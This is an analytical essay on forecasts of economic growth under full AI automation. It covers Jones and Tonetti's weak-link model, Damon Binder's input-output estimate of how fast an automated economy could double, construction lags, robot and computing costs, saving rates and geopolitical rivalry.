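All of these growth rates depend on machines doing every essential task. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links, which are tasks that improve slowly, cannot be replaced by others, and so limit total output.

Suppose a product takes ten hours to make. Nine hours go to tasks machines can speed up, and one goes to a task only a person can do. With machines ten times faster, the product takes 1.9 hours, and output per hour rises 5.3-fold. With machines a hundred times faster, it takes 1.09 hours, a 9.2-fold gain. Even infinitely fast machines would leave the one human hour, so output per hour can never rise more than tenfold.

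Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build a model of the whole economy around this idea. (This is Charles Jones, who works at Stanford with Christopher Tonetti.) How much one slow task matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. Suppose machines become infinitely good at tasks that now account for a share m of all costs, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

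(1/(1 − m))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The ten-hour example corresponds to m = 0.9 and σ = 0.5. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2% if σ = 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti now use.

The calculation for cognitive work assumes that it earns half of all labour income, or a third of GDP. Automating it with infinite productivity raises output by about 19% at σ = 0.3, by 50% at σ = 0.5 and more than threefold at σ = 0.75. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) also reports 19%, but describes the automated work as half of all economic inputs. The formula would give 35% for that share at σ = 0.3. The calculation also assumes that displaced office workers stay idle. Output would rise further if some of them moved into the remaining tasks.

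There is good evidence that σ is below 1 for computing. Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a phone has more than 100 million times as many transistors as the machines of the early 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have shifted much of their spending towards it as it got cheaper. Instead, information technology's share of American output has stayed between about 3% and 4.5% since 1985. But computers in those decades could do only certain tasks and needed people for the rest, so we can't infer from their record how an economy would use a machine that could do every task.

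Jones and Tonetti base their forecast on how automation has progressed. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks essential to each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one at different dates, which they call a "heroic measurement". In American private business, about 1.7% of the tasks still done by people passed to machines each year. Machines also improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If automation had stopped in 1950, private business would have lost at least 87% of its later productivity growth. These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If the true pace of automation was half what it reported, the minimum gap between machines' and people's yearly rates of improvement would fall from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

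In their simulation of the future, new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the additional output pays for more research. This loop speeds growth up gradually. The gains of 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060 come from their January draft. The March version lowers them to about 3% and 13%, and Charles Jones's slides from May raise them slightly, to about 4% and 15%. The forecast has changed little, and in all three versions growth stays close to its present rate for the next few decades.

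The distant future is much less settled. If people keep 3% of tasks forever, growth in the March version eventually falls to the slow rate at which people improve. If machines take over every task, growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti also simulate a case in which the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, and growth slowly approaches 19% a year. The three paths are almost indistinguishable for the first 75 years.

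Whether growth explodes in the case of a vanishing human share depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. They approximate it as

Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) / 3%

where x is the yearly automation rate, 0.5% is the rate at which people improve and 3% is initial growth in total output. With x = 1.7% and σ = 0.3, Φ is just under 1. With σ = 0.5, which they used in January, it is about 1.3. The choice between two plausible elasticities thus decides whether growth eventually explodes. Even an explosion could take a very long time to arrive, and a rough formula in the January slides put it 178 years away.

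Jones and Tonetti also try a faster case, in which machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth nears 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people still do some essential task. In the May slides, growth reaches 13% by 2040. The simulated economy was already growing by more than 4% a year in 2020, about twice the actual trend, so the dates are not forecasts. But the case does show how long weak links can delay an explosion, which takes roughly 40 years in the simulation even though Φ is about 2.

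Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts much of this model but rejects its automation rate. Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general labour as well as a typical person by about 2030, and growth of at least 30% by 2040. He objects that the historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI that can learn many kinds of task. This is a fair criticism of any forecast that extrapolates from past automation. His own date for robots rests largely on the assumption that rapid progress in cognitive tasks will carry over to physical ones, and he gives little evidence that it will.

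Simulations that allow for this uncertainty give a wide range of results. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025), a RAND study, compares two simulated economies between 2025 and 2045. In one, AI remains a tool that helps people. In the other, AI agents can replace workers and researchers and copy themselves. The economy with agents grows faster by a mean of 3.8 percentage points a year and a median of 2.6. Because both economies have AI, these figures measure the added growth from agents, not the total gain from AI. Part of the difference also comes from Sytsma's assumption that human population growth limits only the economy with tools.

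The growth gap varies widely between simulations. A steady gap of 3.8 percentage points would make the economy with agents about twice as large as the economy with tools after 20 years. But Sytsma finds it more than three times as large on average, because in a few simulations it becomes larger by several orders of magnitude. Where agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce, the gap reaches 25 points or more by 2045. In about 2% of simulations, the economy with tools grows faster because the agents are inefficient and short of computing power.

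### Which tasks have to be automated

The economics of these models is more similar than their forecasts suggest. Growth explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model when machines take over every task, and growth in Erdil and Besiroglu's model would slow if people kept an essential task. The dispute is over whether any essential task will stay human or any essential input will stay fixed in supply.

Machines can remove the limit that human labour places on growth even if they do some tasks inefficiently. Suppose the last tenth of tasks needs ten times as much capital as the others, and production needs all tasks in fixed proportions. The capital-output ratio then rises from 3 to 5.7. If the economy reinvests everything, it still grows at 0.125 per year and doubles every five and a half years. If it invested only a quarter of its output, it couldn't replace the machines that wore out, and it would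 do better to leave those tasks to people. Bayesian Investor's claim that σ stops mattering once machines can do every task is therefore right about the human limit but goes too far on the growth rate.

Growth also depends on what the human tasks produce. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades include caring for a confused patient at night, running a kindergarten class, playing professional sport and rewiring a renovated building. An economy could multiply its steelworks and robot factories without automating kindergartens. It would have more trouble if it couldn't automate electrical work, because every new factory needs wiring.

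Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines can replace people in making machines, but consumer goods still need human labour. Suppose 90% of capital goes into making more capital, v is 3 and d is 0.05. The number of machines then grows by about 25% a year, compounded continuously. If machines have a weight of one third in making consumer goods, consumption grows by about 8% a year. If consumer goods depend more strictly on human labour, consumption grows only as fast as people become more productive, however many machines there are. Physical output could therefore grow very fast while living standards improved much more slowly, although owners might then see little reason to keep building machines.

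Natural resources limit machine-building more directly, because factories need them too. Trammell and Korinek think a hard limit is unlikely in the foreseeable future, since less than 5% of income goes to natural resources and this share isn't noticeably rising. But the low share shows only that resources are plentiful at today's scale of production. It is weak evidence of what they would cost in an economy a thousand times larger, a size the economy would reach in ten years if output doubled every year.

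## How fast today's industry could reproduce itself

The formula g = s/v − d treats the economy as a single kind of machine that copies itself. The time a real economy takes to copy itself depends on every supplier in the chain, because a machine factory needs steel, a steelworks needs electricity and a power station needs machines. Damon Binder follows that chain through the United States economy in Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. His figure of 0.59 per year is the most explicit lower bound anyone has claimed for the maximum growth rate of a fully automated economy.

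### What an input-output table records

Each column of an input-output table lists what one industry bought to make its product. The column for aluminium smelting shows how many dollars smelters spent on electricity, ore and machining for each dollar of aluminium they produced. The column for aircraft includes the aluminium that aircraft makers bought. The entries are in dollars, but the industries are narrow enough that the dollars roughly track tonnes and kilowatt-hours. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis then takes years to assemble the tables, so the newest detailed set describes 2017.

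The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In his August essay, Binder recounts that in 1945 Leontief projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. Industrial recipes can evidently stay stable over five years of ordinary growth, but Binder needs them to hold in an economy many times larger.

Purchases alone don't show what a factory owns. A car maker uses up steel all year, but it may have bought its presses a decade ago. Binder therefore adds government accounts of the equipment and buildings that each industry holds and how fast they wear out. If nobody consumes anything and the economy doesn't trade, everything an industry makes goes to one of three uses:

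output = inputs used up + replacement of worn-out capital + new capital

For all industries at once, this becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists each industry's yearly output. For each unit of that output, A gives the amount of each good the industry uses up, B gives the stock of each capital good it needs, and D gives the amount of that stock it must replace each year. If every industry grows at rate g, each needs new capital each year equal to g times what it already has, which is the last term.

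### A two-industry example

Suppose an economy makes only machines and steel. To make one machine a year, a factory needs half a machine in place and uses up 0.4 units of steel. To make one unit of steel a year, a steelworks needs one machine and uses up 0.1 units of steel. Every year, 10% of all machines wear out.

If the economy starts with 85 machines, of which 45 make machines and 40 make steel, it produces 90 machines and 40 units of steel a year. The steelworks use 4 units of the steel and the machine factories use the other 36. Wear destroys 8.5 machines a year, so the economy gains 81.5, or 0.96 for each machine it started with. If the two industries keep sharing new machines in the same ratio, the economy grows at 0.96 per year and doubles in a little under nine months.

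No other split would give faster growth. With 50 machines making machines and 35 making steel, the factories could build 100 machines a year but would have steel for only 79. With those numbers roughly reversed, they would build 70 and leave some steel unused. Including the steel supply chain roughly halves the growth rate, which would be 1.9 if machines needed no steel.

We can find the best split by hand for two industries, but not for hundreds. Rearranging the balance gives

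(I − A − D)⁻¹Bx = (1/g)x

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list it multiplies unchanged. The matrix on the left turns a list of outputs into all the production, direct and indirect, that it would take to build the capital behind those outputs. We are looking for a list that keeps its proportions when the matrix multiplies it. Mathematicians call such a list an eigenvector, and the factor by which it grows or shrinks an eigenvalue. The eigenvalue here is 1/g. It is the number of years the economy would need to build a second copy of its capital if the new machines stood idle until the copy was complete. In the example this takes 1.04 years (85 divided by 81.5), but the economy doubles sooner because new machines start work straight away.

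A theorem by Oskar Perron and Georg Frobenius shows that exactly one such mix has a positive amount of every good. The mathematician John von Neumann showed that no other mix can keep growing faster, so this mix grows at the von Neumann growth rate.

### The calculation for 398 industries

Binder applies this to the 398 goods and services that have a matching industry in the American tables. For capital, he uses each industry's equipment and buildings, divided into roughly 60 types, and adds public works that private industry depends on. Highways add $4.9 trillion, water and sewage systems $1.5 trillion and public power utilities $0.7 trillion, bringing the total to about $34 trillion.

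The growth rate also depends on how many hours a week this capital runs, and Binder considers four levels. At the first, plants run as they did when the Census Bureau surveyed them. At full production, they keep their present shifts but leave no machine idle. In emergency use, they run day and night, as in a war, stopping only for routine maintenance, tool changes and cooling. The last level is a theoretical limit of 168 hours a week, nonstop. The table shows annual growth rates, with each row adding a cost to the row above.

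| Costs included | Today's use | Full production | Emergency use | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction lags | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |

Even the slowest case in the table doubles the economy in about 18 months. In the simple model with a capital-output ratio of 3, the economy grew at 0.28 per year when it reinvested everything. Binder's economy grows faster because it builds few houses or shops and so needs less capital per unit of output. If about 7% of capital wears out each year, a growth rate of 0.61 per year corresponds to a ratio of roughly 1.5.

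The fastest-growing mix of industries would also be very different from today's, with construction rising from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, machinery from 1.1% to 17.1% and basic metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Real economies would need years to reach this mix, according to Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. This mix's growth rate depends partly on whether AI can replace lawyers, because the 2017 recipes include the legal services that steelworks and machine factories buy, and the calculation assumes that machines supply those too. The August essay concludes that it makes no difference whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters, which is right for babysitters but not for lawyers.

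Binder expects an automated economy to run somewhere between the last two columns. The final column is the less reliable of the two. For mining, he measures current operation partly by miners' average working week, which is 46 hours, but many large mines already run around the clock in shifts. The column therefore probably overstates how much more a mine could produce by running continuously. Wear matters less, since growth at emergency use would fall by only about 0.025 if machines wore out in proportion to their use instead of their age.

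### What replacing the workers costs

In the first row of the table, machines do all human work at no cost. The second row includes the cost of robot bodies and the computing that controls them.

In Binder's central case, a robot body costs $30,000 and works nearly all 8,760 hours of the year. It therefore replaces about four full-time workers, at $7,500 per worker. Humanoid robots currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars because manufacturers build few of them and do much of the engineering to order. Binder argues that they could cost less because they contain much the same parts as cars. Unitree already sells a child-sized model for about $13,500, and Tesla is aiming for less than $20,000 for a full-sized one. Binder calls a mass-production cost below $100,000 plausible, but his central case requires $30,000. Nobody has a production recipe for a factory that makes such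 robots in large numbers, so he combines the recipes of other industries: 40% machinery, 30% electronics, 20% motor vehicles and 10% electrical equipment.

For computing, Binder considers a server with eight AI processors that performs about 3 × 10^16 operations per second. The server costs $275,000, or $425,000 with its share of the building, cooling, power supply and network. He assumes that matching a human brain takes 10^15 operations per second, the central estimate in a 2020 report by Joe Carlsmith, so the server could run the equivalent of 30 brains at once. Because people work only about 2,000 hours a year and servers can run all the time, it would replace about 130 workers, at roughly $3,300 each. Before adjusting for hours, the server costs about $14,000 per brain, close to Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of $15,000 for one worker's hardware.

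Together these costs lower growth at emergency use from 0.85 to 0.79. The effect is small because the machines cost so little compared with the wages they save. At $70,000 per worker, the server would replace over $9 million of labour a year and earn back its cost in about two and a half weeks. (Binder puts it at about a week.)

If robot bodies and computing both cost ten times as much, growth before mining costs and lags falls to 0.46 a year at emergency use, which is a doubling every 18 months, and to 0.33 at today's use. This is a severe test for robots, because $300,000 is roughly today's price for a robot body. It is milder for computing, because the tenfold case reaches only the bottom of Restrepo's range for the brain, which is 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second. At the top of that range, replacing each worker would take $3.3 million of hardware. If the hardware lasted ten years,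 renewing it would cost $330,000 a year, nearly five times the worker's pay, so nobody would use it.

Binder's bound therefore still holds if the estimated cost of computing is off by a factor of ten, but not, at present prices, if it is off by a factor of a thousand. The larger error is less worrying because computing keeps getting cheaper. AI systems also already do some tasks for far less than people charge, although these are tasks such as transcription and routine translation, not the ones a robot electrician would have to do.

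### Waiting for new factories

The third row of the table doubles the capital that mines and oil and gas wells need per unit of output, to allow roughly for poorer deposits and a move away from fossil fuels. The fourth row deals with the construction lag, the time between committing materials to new capital and getting the first output from it.

Construction delays matter more when an economy grows faster. At an interest rate of 5%, tying up a factory's capital for two years before it opens adds about 10% to its cost. An economy growing at a continuous rate of 0.8 per year becomes nearly five times larger in two years, and the materials in an unfinished factory contribute nothing to that growth.

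A one-good model shows how this lowers the growth rate. Suppose each unit of capital makes a units of new capital per year, and new capital takes T years to enter service. The capital that starts work today was made T years ago, when the stock was smaller by a factor of e^(−gT). The growth rate is therefore

g = a·e^(−gT)

With no lag, g equals a. With a = 1 and a lag of half a year, we have to find g by trial because it appears on both sides of the equation. A guess of 0.8 makes the right side 0.67, so the guess is too high. A guess of 0.7 makes it 0.705, so g is about 0.70. The six-month lag therefore lowers the growth rate by 30%, and a two-year lag would lower it to 0.43.

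Binder's full calculation uses an average lag of six months for structures and one month for equipment. The lag for structures is shorter than the construction time because builders use materials throughout the project. If they use them at an even pace, a factory that takes a year to build ties up each dollar of material for six months on average. Most factories today take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could finish in three to six months, so his six-month average lag assumes slower construction than he expects.

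Structures make up about half of all capital, so the two lags average a little under three and a half months. Putting that lag and a = 0.70 into the one-good formula gives 0.59, the same result as the calculation with 398 industries. Even an average lag of two years for structures and six months for equipment still gives 0.46, starting from 0.79 before mining costs.

Lags matter more as the rest of production speeds up. With T fixed at half a year, doubling a from 1 to 2 raises growth from 0.70 to only 1.13, and raising a to 10 gives only 2.65. An economy with extremely productive machines would gain more from opening its factories sooner than from improving the machines further.

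### Production methods for cheap labour

Firms chose their 2017 production methods when labour was expensive and borrowing was cheap. Full automation would reverse both conditions. By Binder's figures, robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8% of the present wage, while an economy that can double its capital in a year loses a great deal by tying capital up for decades. Part 3 of his series lets industries adapt their methods to the new conditions.

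It starts from 0.68 per year at emergency use instead of 0.59. The new baseline includes robots, computing and separate lags for each industry, but leaves out the extra cost of mining and energy. Binder bases the lags on how long the work itself takes. For example, a large transformer takes about three months to build, though buyers today may wait years for one. He then shortens these times to the fastest anyone has demonstrated and removes permits and other regulatory delays.

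The most convincing change is to remove what industry buys only because it employs people. A mining company pays for workers' lunches, payroll systems, office space and truck cabs. Binder removes such purchases almost entirely where their purpose is clear, and takes 10% off the cost of structures and vehicles that include some comforts for people. For services such as accounting and law, he has to guess how much to remove, because an automated firm would still need some of them. Growth rises to 0.88, mostly because the economy no longer needs offices.

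Industry could also use cheaper capital that wears out sooner. If the economy doubles every year, it becomes a billion times larger over the life of a 30-year machine, so the machine's output in its last decades hardly matters, and a cheaper, less durable one would be a better investment. Binder has little evidence on how much cheaper engineers could make capital goods. His cautious case assumes that every capital good can become 10% cheaper. His more ambitious limits for each type of good come from the AI model Claude, which listed the main components and estimated how far each could shrink. Binder acknowledges that no measurements support these limits.

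Two further changes rely on extrapolating from today's evidence. The best tenth of American factories produce at least 50% more than average from the same inputs, and Binder assumes that AI management could close about a third of that gap. Industries could also go back to using more workers and less equipment. In his model, half of all industries cut their production equipment per unit of output by more than half. The studies behind the model measured how firms react to small changes in wages, and he extrapolates them to a wage fall of more than 90%, so he warns readers not to take these numbers too seriously. All four changes together give a rate of between 1.28 and 1.41 per year.

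Binder also tries to measure the last change from history. American input-output tables go back to 1947, and if labour is treated as free, the economy's von Neumann growth rate has more than halved since then. Progress in manufacturing mostly meant replacing workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also the amount of capital needed to make each tonne of steel. A 1947 steelworks with fifty workers and simple equipment would be a poor investment today, but if labour cost almost nothing, it would be a better investment than a modern works with five workers and far more machinery.

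Binder imagines five separate economies, from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017, which can trade only the 97 of 398 goods and services that have stayed similar. The 1947 economy wouldn't be enough by itself, because it couldn't make computer chips. Each economy uses the methods of its own year, except that all of them get their robots and computing from 2017. A computer program then finds the combination that grows fastest. In that combination, the oldest economies do most of the heavy industry and the 1987 economy makes most of the machinery.

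Binder calculates growth of 1.12 per year when he removes spending on human workers and lets the five economies trade only goods he can compare in physical units, such as tonnes or kilowatt-hours. Growth rises to between 1.69 and 1.84 per year when he includes all 97 goods and assumes better management and cheaper capital. Based on these results, his overall estimate is a judgement that growth would be between 1 and 2 per year, a doubling every four to eight months.

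The lower part of that range has much better support. Comparing machinery from 1987 and 2017 requires adjusting old sales figures for inflation, and price indexes account poorly for changes in quality. Even the physical comparison is incomplete, because some of the equipment that steelworks and power stations have added since 1947 controls pollution. An economy that went back to the old methods would save the cost of that equipment but produce more pollution.

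### How firm the lower bound is

Part 1 assumes full automation, but the August essay argues that a few remaining human tasks would do limited harm to growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move into it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. The arithmetic is correct if the freed workers can do the remaining task. If that task were wiring, for example, former accountants would first have to train as electricians. Growing 20-fold also takes only a little over four doublings, after which the weak links described by Jones and Tonetti would limit growth again unless machines had learned the last task.

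The model also assumes that a recipe works equally well at any scale. A hundred steelworks need exactly a hundred times the inputs of one, and they never run out of suitable sites, cooling water or ships. The model can therefore overestimate growth where these run short, or underestimate it where mass production lowers costs, as it often does. Semiconductors are the hardest case. Readers of Part 1 asked whether an economy could double its most advanced chip factories every year. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the capital an expanding economy needs, so it could afford to spend more on them and order them earlier, but he had not studied the industry in detail. Averages over hundreds of industries can't answer the question, because a single supplier that expands slowly could delay the rest.

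The calculation leaves out foreign trade, which is right for the world as a whole because it has nobody to trade with. For the United States alone, it assumes that Americans could make everything they now import, using the recipes of whatever plants still operate in the country.

Binder checks whether American data are unusual by repeating the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries with a coarser table of 45 industries. He leaves out the United Kingdom, whose capital figures look unreliable, and Ireland, where multinationals inflate measured output by shifting profits into the country. The rates for the other countries range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with a mean of 0.54. The American rate is also 0.54, compared with 0.61 in the detailed tables. Coarse tables apparently understate growth a little, and Part 2 of the series finds the same with 71 industries. French and German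 factories are unlikely to differ this much, so part of the spread probably comes from how each country's statisticians value capital.

These checks use the same method, so they would not reveal an error in it. In Forethought's essay, Davidson and Hadshar used a different method and got a doubling time of about a year, though Davidson also commented on Binder's drafts. Epoch AI studied how quickly manufacturers could expand the supply of robot parts and found that output of established kinds of robot has doubled every 10 to 16 months. That is close to Binder's rate, but it describes one small industry that could draw inputs from the rest of the economy.

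Nobody seems to have published an independent recalculation from the same tables. Binder posted the series online without peer review. He writes that he produced the appendices, which contain the equations and explain how he handled the data, with heavy AI assistance and polished them less than the main text. Mistakes there would be the hardest for readers to spot. In May 2026 he revised the robot and computing costs, which lowered the growth rates moderately.

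The data are also less detailed for capital, which matters most for the result. The recipes cover 398 industries, but the accounts of what each industry owns cover only about 70 groups, and every industry in a group gets the same amount of capital per dollar of output.

A more serious problem is that the accounts value capital at its cost new minus depreciation. A ten-year-old press may be worth half its original price because half its life is over, yet still stamp as many parts as a new one. The calculation then credits half a press with a full press's output. An economy that doubles every year would have to build almost all its presses new, at full cost. The size of this error is unclear, but if existing capital is worth 70% of its cost new and works just as well, the economy needs over 40% more capital than Binder assumes, and his 0.59 falls to roughly 0.4.

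Energy costs could lower the bound by a similar amount. The doubled cost of mining in the third row is supposed to cover the switch from fossil fuels to renewable power. But when Part 1 models that switch directly, growth before lags is 0.45 with solar panels and batteries and 0.50 with nuclear power, compared with 0.70 in the table. The same lags reduce these figures to about 0.40 and 0.44. The headline figure of 0.59 is therefore a bound for an economy that keeps burning fossil fuels.

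Solar power and the 70% correction to capital would together bring growth to about 0.27 per year, assuming that 7% of capital wears out annually. This rate, a doubling every two and a half years, is just above the threshold for explosive growth. Removing offices and other spending on human workers would raise it further, and Binder's Part 4 considers what better technology could add.

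## How much of the feasible rate would be reached

An economy grows at its von Neumann rate only if it already makes the right mix of goods and invests everything it can spare in new capital. Modern economies do neither. People consume about four-fifths of what they produce, as Binder notes, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Even with full automation, growth would therefore start well below 0.59 per year and might stay there.

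### Changing what the economy makes

Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* opens with a simple calculation. Suppose investors put a share f of GDP each year into an automated sector that reinvests all its own output and so grows at rate g. If the rest of the economy stands still, total output doubles after

t = ln(1 + gv/f) / g

years, where ln is the natural logarithm and v is the capital-output ratio. Americans put about 13% of GDP into structures, equipment and housing. If all of that went to the automated sector, with g = 0.59 and v = 3, output would double in about four and a half years. With only 0.1% of GDP it would take about 13 years. (Binder's inputs differ slightly and give about five years and about twelve.) Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 less than triples the wait, because the sector's own growth soon dwarfs what outsiders put in.

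But an economy that mostly produces meals, medical care and houses can't always switch to making machine tools, because few of its companies could fill a sudden order for robot factories. Binder's main model therefore divides the American economy into 71 sectors, each with output limited by the capital it owns. An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much of each sector's capacity to use and where to send new capital. The planner must keep consumption in every sector at or above today's level, and the model assumes that foreign trade stays as it is and production methods don't improve.

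Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the United States makes little of either compared with what fast growth needs. Energy is the slowest of the important sectors. The whole economy already uses it, so the planner can divert little, and power stations need a lot of capital. If plants run day and night and new capital can be used immediately, energy output doubles in 2.4 years. At today's operating hours it takes 4.3 years. The supply of robots does not limit growth, and their number passes 20 million around the fourth year.

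The table shows how many years energy output takes to double and to quadruple when plants run day and night.

| Maximum share of GDP invested | No construction lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4, then 3.8 | 4.1, then 6.0 | 5.6, then 7.8 |
| 50% | 2.6, then 4.5 | 4.3, then 6.6 | 5.8, then 8.4 |
| 30% | 3.8, then 6.6 | 5.3, then 8.5 | 6.7, then over 10 |

Binder considers four to five years most plausible for the first doubling of energy output. Investing more than about 70% of GDP doesn't shorten it, because the industries that make capital goods can't absorb the money any faster. With half of GDP invested and a half-year lag, energy output grows by an average of 17% a year during the first doubling and 35% during the second. So for roughly the first four years after full automation, energy growth would average well below the 30% a year that counts as explosive.

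The second doubling is quicker because by then the economy makes mostly machinery, metals and construction. Economists call the underlying result the turnpike theorem, because a driver with a long way to go takes the turnpike, or toll motorway, even if it lies off the direct route, and leaves it only near the destination. Similarly, a planner who wants as many shoes as possible in twenty years should first build up the fastest-growing mix of industries, and switch to shoe factories near the end. A planner who wants electricity would follow almost the same path for most of that time. Binder therefore doesn't need to know what the owners of an automated economy want, provided that they want it later and in large amounts.

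Tearing down what the economy no longer needs and salvaging the parts would gain the planner a few months at most, even under generous assumptions about salvage. The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, but people still use most of it, and a demolished house yields few parts for a steelworks.

These times are optimistic because the planner foresees the whole transition and never builds the wrong factory, whereas real investors would compete for the same scarce machine tools. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, and factories to hire more people while the boom lasts. The model also starts with all robot designs finished and firms in every industry already knowing how to use them. On the other hand, it starts from the industries of 2017, and an economy close to full automation would probably have built many robot and chip factories already.

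### How much people would save

Once the economy has the right mix of industries, its growth depends on how much of its output people choose to consume. Economists often approach this choice with a rule that goes back to the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey in 1928:

g = (r − ρ)/η

Here g is the growth rate people would choose and r is the yearly return on investment. In a fully automated economy, r equals the von Neumann rate, since that is how fast reinvested output multiplies. Impatience, ρ (rho), is the yearly rate at which people discount future enjoyment, partly because they might not live to have it. η (eta) measures how fast an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If η is 1, a person who consumes 1% more values an extra dollar about 1% less, and if η is 2, about 2% less.

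The rule balances consuming a dollar now against investing it at a return of r. If consumption grows at rate g, a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today, by ηg because people will be richer and by ρ because they have to wait. When r is larger than ηg + ρ, people gain by consuming less now and investing more, which raises g until r equals ηg + ρ.

With r = 0.59, ρ = 0.10 and η = 1.5, the rule gives a growth rate of 0.33 per year, or a doubling in just over two years, close to the 0.32 per year in Binder's example. People in this economy reinvest about 55% of the output left after replacing worn-out capital.

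An impatience of 10% a year is high for normal times, when economists often assume 1% or 2%. Binder allows for it because an economy transformed by AI may be dangerous, and people who doubt that they will survive have less reason to save. At ρ = 0.02 the growth rate is 0.38. The value of η matters more. Binder cites estimates from about 1 to 2, and a survey of more than 200 economists whose answers averaged 1.35. With η = 1 and ρ = 0.02, growth is 0.57, almost the full feasible rate. With η = 2 and ρ = 0.10, it is about 0.25, or 28% a year, just below the threshold for explosive growth.

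Saving decisions have a larger proportional effect on growth if the feasible rate is lower. Solar power and a correction for undervalued capital could together reduce Binder's bound from 0.59 to about 0.27. At ρ = 0.10 and η = 1.5, people would then choose a continuous growth rate of 0.11 per year, or about 12% annually. That is slightly faster than China grew in its three best decades, and it would double the economy every six years.

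We shouldn't put much trust in any of these numbers. Economists estimate η from people whose income changes by a few percent a year, and nobody has observed how people save when capital earns 59%. The rule also breaks down when η = 1 and people have no impatience, because it then implies that they should reinvest everything and never consume anything. Binder doesn't apply it to the transition, because he sees no good reason to expect any particular model of saving to hold. Valuable new consumer goods could lower saving, and a military build-up could raise it.

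In his August essay, Binder assumes more simply that an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months. That is a rate of 0.42, well over half of 0.59, so he probably has in mind plants that run closer to nonstop. The goods and services people receive would also double every 20 months, so after the first few years, high saving would not require anyone to live worse than today.

### Who would buy the output

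Hammond's worry that production would outrun consumption can be put more simply. Factories ultimately make things because people want them. A household that buys a car every ten years won't start buying one every month just because factories can make them that fast, so growth should slow to the pace at which people want more.

People want far more than the economy now produces. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, before counting things that cheaper production would make newly affordable, such as custom-built mansions and round-the-clock care. But an economy that doubles every year grows tenfold in three years and four months, so demand on this scale would cover only the beginning of an industrial explosion. People also need money to buy what they want. Most of those who would like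 a wealthy American's house can't pay for one now, and under full automation they could no longer earn the money by working, so someone would have to give them a share of the income from the machines.

A better answer is that an economy growing at full speed sells little to households. Steelworks buy machines, machine makers buy steel, and the owners of both reinvest their profits in expansion. This can go on as long as the owners want more capital, but we still need to explain why they would.

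Rivalry is one reason growth might come close to the feasible rate. Suppose two countries of equal size can both grow at 0.80 per year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half. After two years, the first produces more than twice as much as the second. Military strength depends largely on industrial output, so a government that chose to consume more and reinvest less could soon face a neighbour with far more drones and shells. Firms that compete for market share face similar pressure. In Moorhouse's interview with him, Binder argues that competition makes restraint unstable.

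The historical evidence on whether rivalry makes countries give up consumption is mixed. The United States devoted around 40% of its output to the military at the height of the Second World War. In the later decades of its rivalry with the Soviet Union, it spent less than a tenth, and Americans went on buying cars and houses. China has invested more than 40% of its output for about two decades, one of the highest shares that any large economy has sustained. None of these countries could double its industry in a year or two by saving more, so they had much less to gain from consuming less than they would under full automation. Still, these cases suggest that rivals often accept an uneasy balance and do not match each other's every effort.

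The argument from rivalry also assumes that the people who decide how much to reinvest care more about their position relative to others than about what they or their fellow citizens could consume, and that they can keep acting on that preference. Voters who owned the machines, or could tax them, might be less willing to give up consumption than a dictator or a small group of owners. Binder expects full automation to weaken ordinary people's hold on government, because a state that needs neither their taxes nor their service as soldiers can ignore them, as some oil states already do. If so, full automation could make very fast growth possible while taking power from the people most likely to vote for spending the proceeds. Still, many rulers of oil states have spent their revenue on subsidies, imports and palaces, so rulers do not reliably invest the money when they do not depend on taxpayers.

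Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses why authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, and whether they could win it after losing the race to AGI. One plausible advantage is that such regimes can hold down consumption for years. If so, competition would favour fast growth even where most people would vote against it.

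Some people answer the objection by saying that automated factories could go on building automated factories whether or not anybody wanted the product. This is technically possible, but predicting that it will happen assumes either that the owners want expansion for its own sake or that people no longer control the machines. Someone who expects people to stay in charge and to want roughly what they want now has good reason to expect growth well below the feasible rate, at least after the first few doublings.

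### Chips, permits and refusal

Even if owners wanted to reinvest everything, one supplier might not be able to keep up. This would most likely be the advanced chip industry, because its factories take years to build and depend on a single Dutch company, ASML, for the lithography machines that print the circuits. Chip shortages might not appear in the first doubling, when the economy could draw on existing plants, but could become severe by the third or fourth.

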